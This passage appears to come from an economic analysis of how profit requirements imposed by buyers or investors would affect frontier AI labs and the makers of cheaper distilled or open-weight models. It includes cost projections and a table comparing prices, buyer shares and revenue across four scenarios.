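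As he describes it, this money would help cheaper models at least as much as frontier ones. Public machines can run open-weight models for researchers at prices that don't have to cover costs, which would make it harder for commercial labs to charge for ordinary work. A government would also have to pay for training to replace investors at the frontier, and Matsuoka projects that a single run in 2030 would cost at least $18 billion. A government might pay that for military or strategic reasons, but it would then have less reason to let everyone use the model.

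### What would be left to copy

Makers of cheaper models rely on someone paying to train frontier models. Matsuoka estimates that a frontier run now costs about 40 times as much as reproducing the previous generation's abilities by distillation and further training of open models. He expects the cost of reproducing them to fall towards $5 million by 2030, when a frontier run would cost 3,600 to 7,400 times as much. These low costs depend on developers continuing to release strong open models and on there being recent frontier models to imitate.

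If frontier training stopped, makers of cheaper models would eventually run out of new abilities to copy. A company that wanted a new ability would then have to pay for failed experiments as well as successful ones. It would need higher prices or richer backers, and would start to resemble a frontier lab.

A profit requirement could also lead labs to keep training frontier models but sell only distilled versions of them. This could happen if serving the largest models cost more than customers would pay, but the labs still found them valuable for research. Rivals could then learn from the distilled versions but not from the originals. Cheaper models might seem to be catching up, because public comparisons cover only the models that customers can use. The true gap would be wider, and nobody outside the labs could measure it.

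It is unlikely that all frontier training would stop at once, because OpenAI depends on new investment far more than Anthropic or Google does.

### Three versions of the requirement

The effect of a profit requirement depends on which companies have to meet it. The table uses the first example again, with a frontier model of quality 10 and a cheaper one of quality 8. Each company that has to show a profit raises its price by 20%. The third case, in which investors demand profit from only some companies, has two rows.

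| Who applies the test | Frontier price | Cheaper price | Choose frontier | Choose cheaper | Buy neither | Frontier revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers alone | 2.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 1.00 |
| Investors, to all labs | 2.4 | 1.2 | 40% | 45% | 15% | 0.96 |
| Investors, to the frontier lab only | 2.4 | 1.0 | 30% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 0.72 |
| Investors, to the cheaper model's maker only | 2.0 | 1.2 | 60% | 25% | 15% | 1.20 |

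If only buyers apply the test, those who used frontier models out of habit will switch to cheaper ones, and the rest will stay. Labs will lose some revenue per task but can still raise money, so frontier training will continue and cheaper models will keep learning from it. This case is best for buyers of cheaper models, because somebody else still pays for the research behind them. It is also closest to what happened in the summer of 2026.

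If investors demand profit from every lab, the frontier model loses only a fifth of its buyers and 4% of its revenue, because its rival's price rises too. But companies hosting an open-weight model that is already public would not need to raise its price, so the outcome for these models would be closer to the third row. The profit requirement would affect their makers' next models. The Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax, for example, would have to cut research just as OpenAI would. Buyers would probably use cheaper models more at first, then find that both cheaper and frontier models were improving more slowly.

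A profit requirement has the largest effects when it falls unevenly on companies. If it applied only to frontier labs, it would cut the frontier model's share of buyers from 50% to 30%, which is roughly what supporters of the original argument have in mind. If it applied only to makers of cheaper models, that share would rise to 60%. More realistically, the pressure would differ between frontier labs, which neither row allows for. If investors forced OpenAI to raise its prices while Google kept Gemini's low, many of OpenAI's customers could switch to another frontier model with little or no loss of quality. Frontier systems as a group would then keep most of their users, but the companies that make them would increasingly be those that can afford to lose money on AI.
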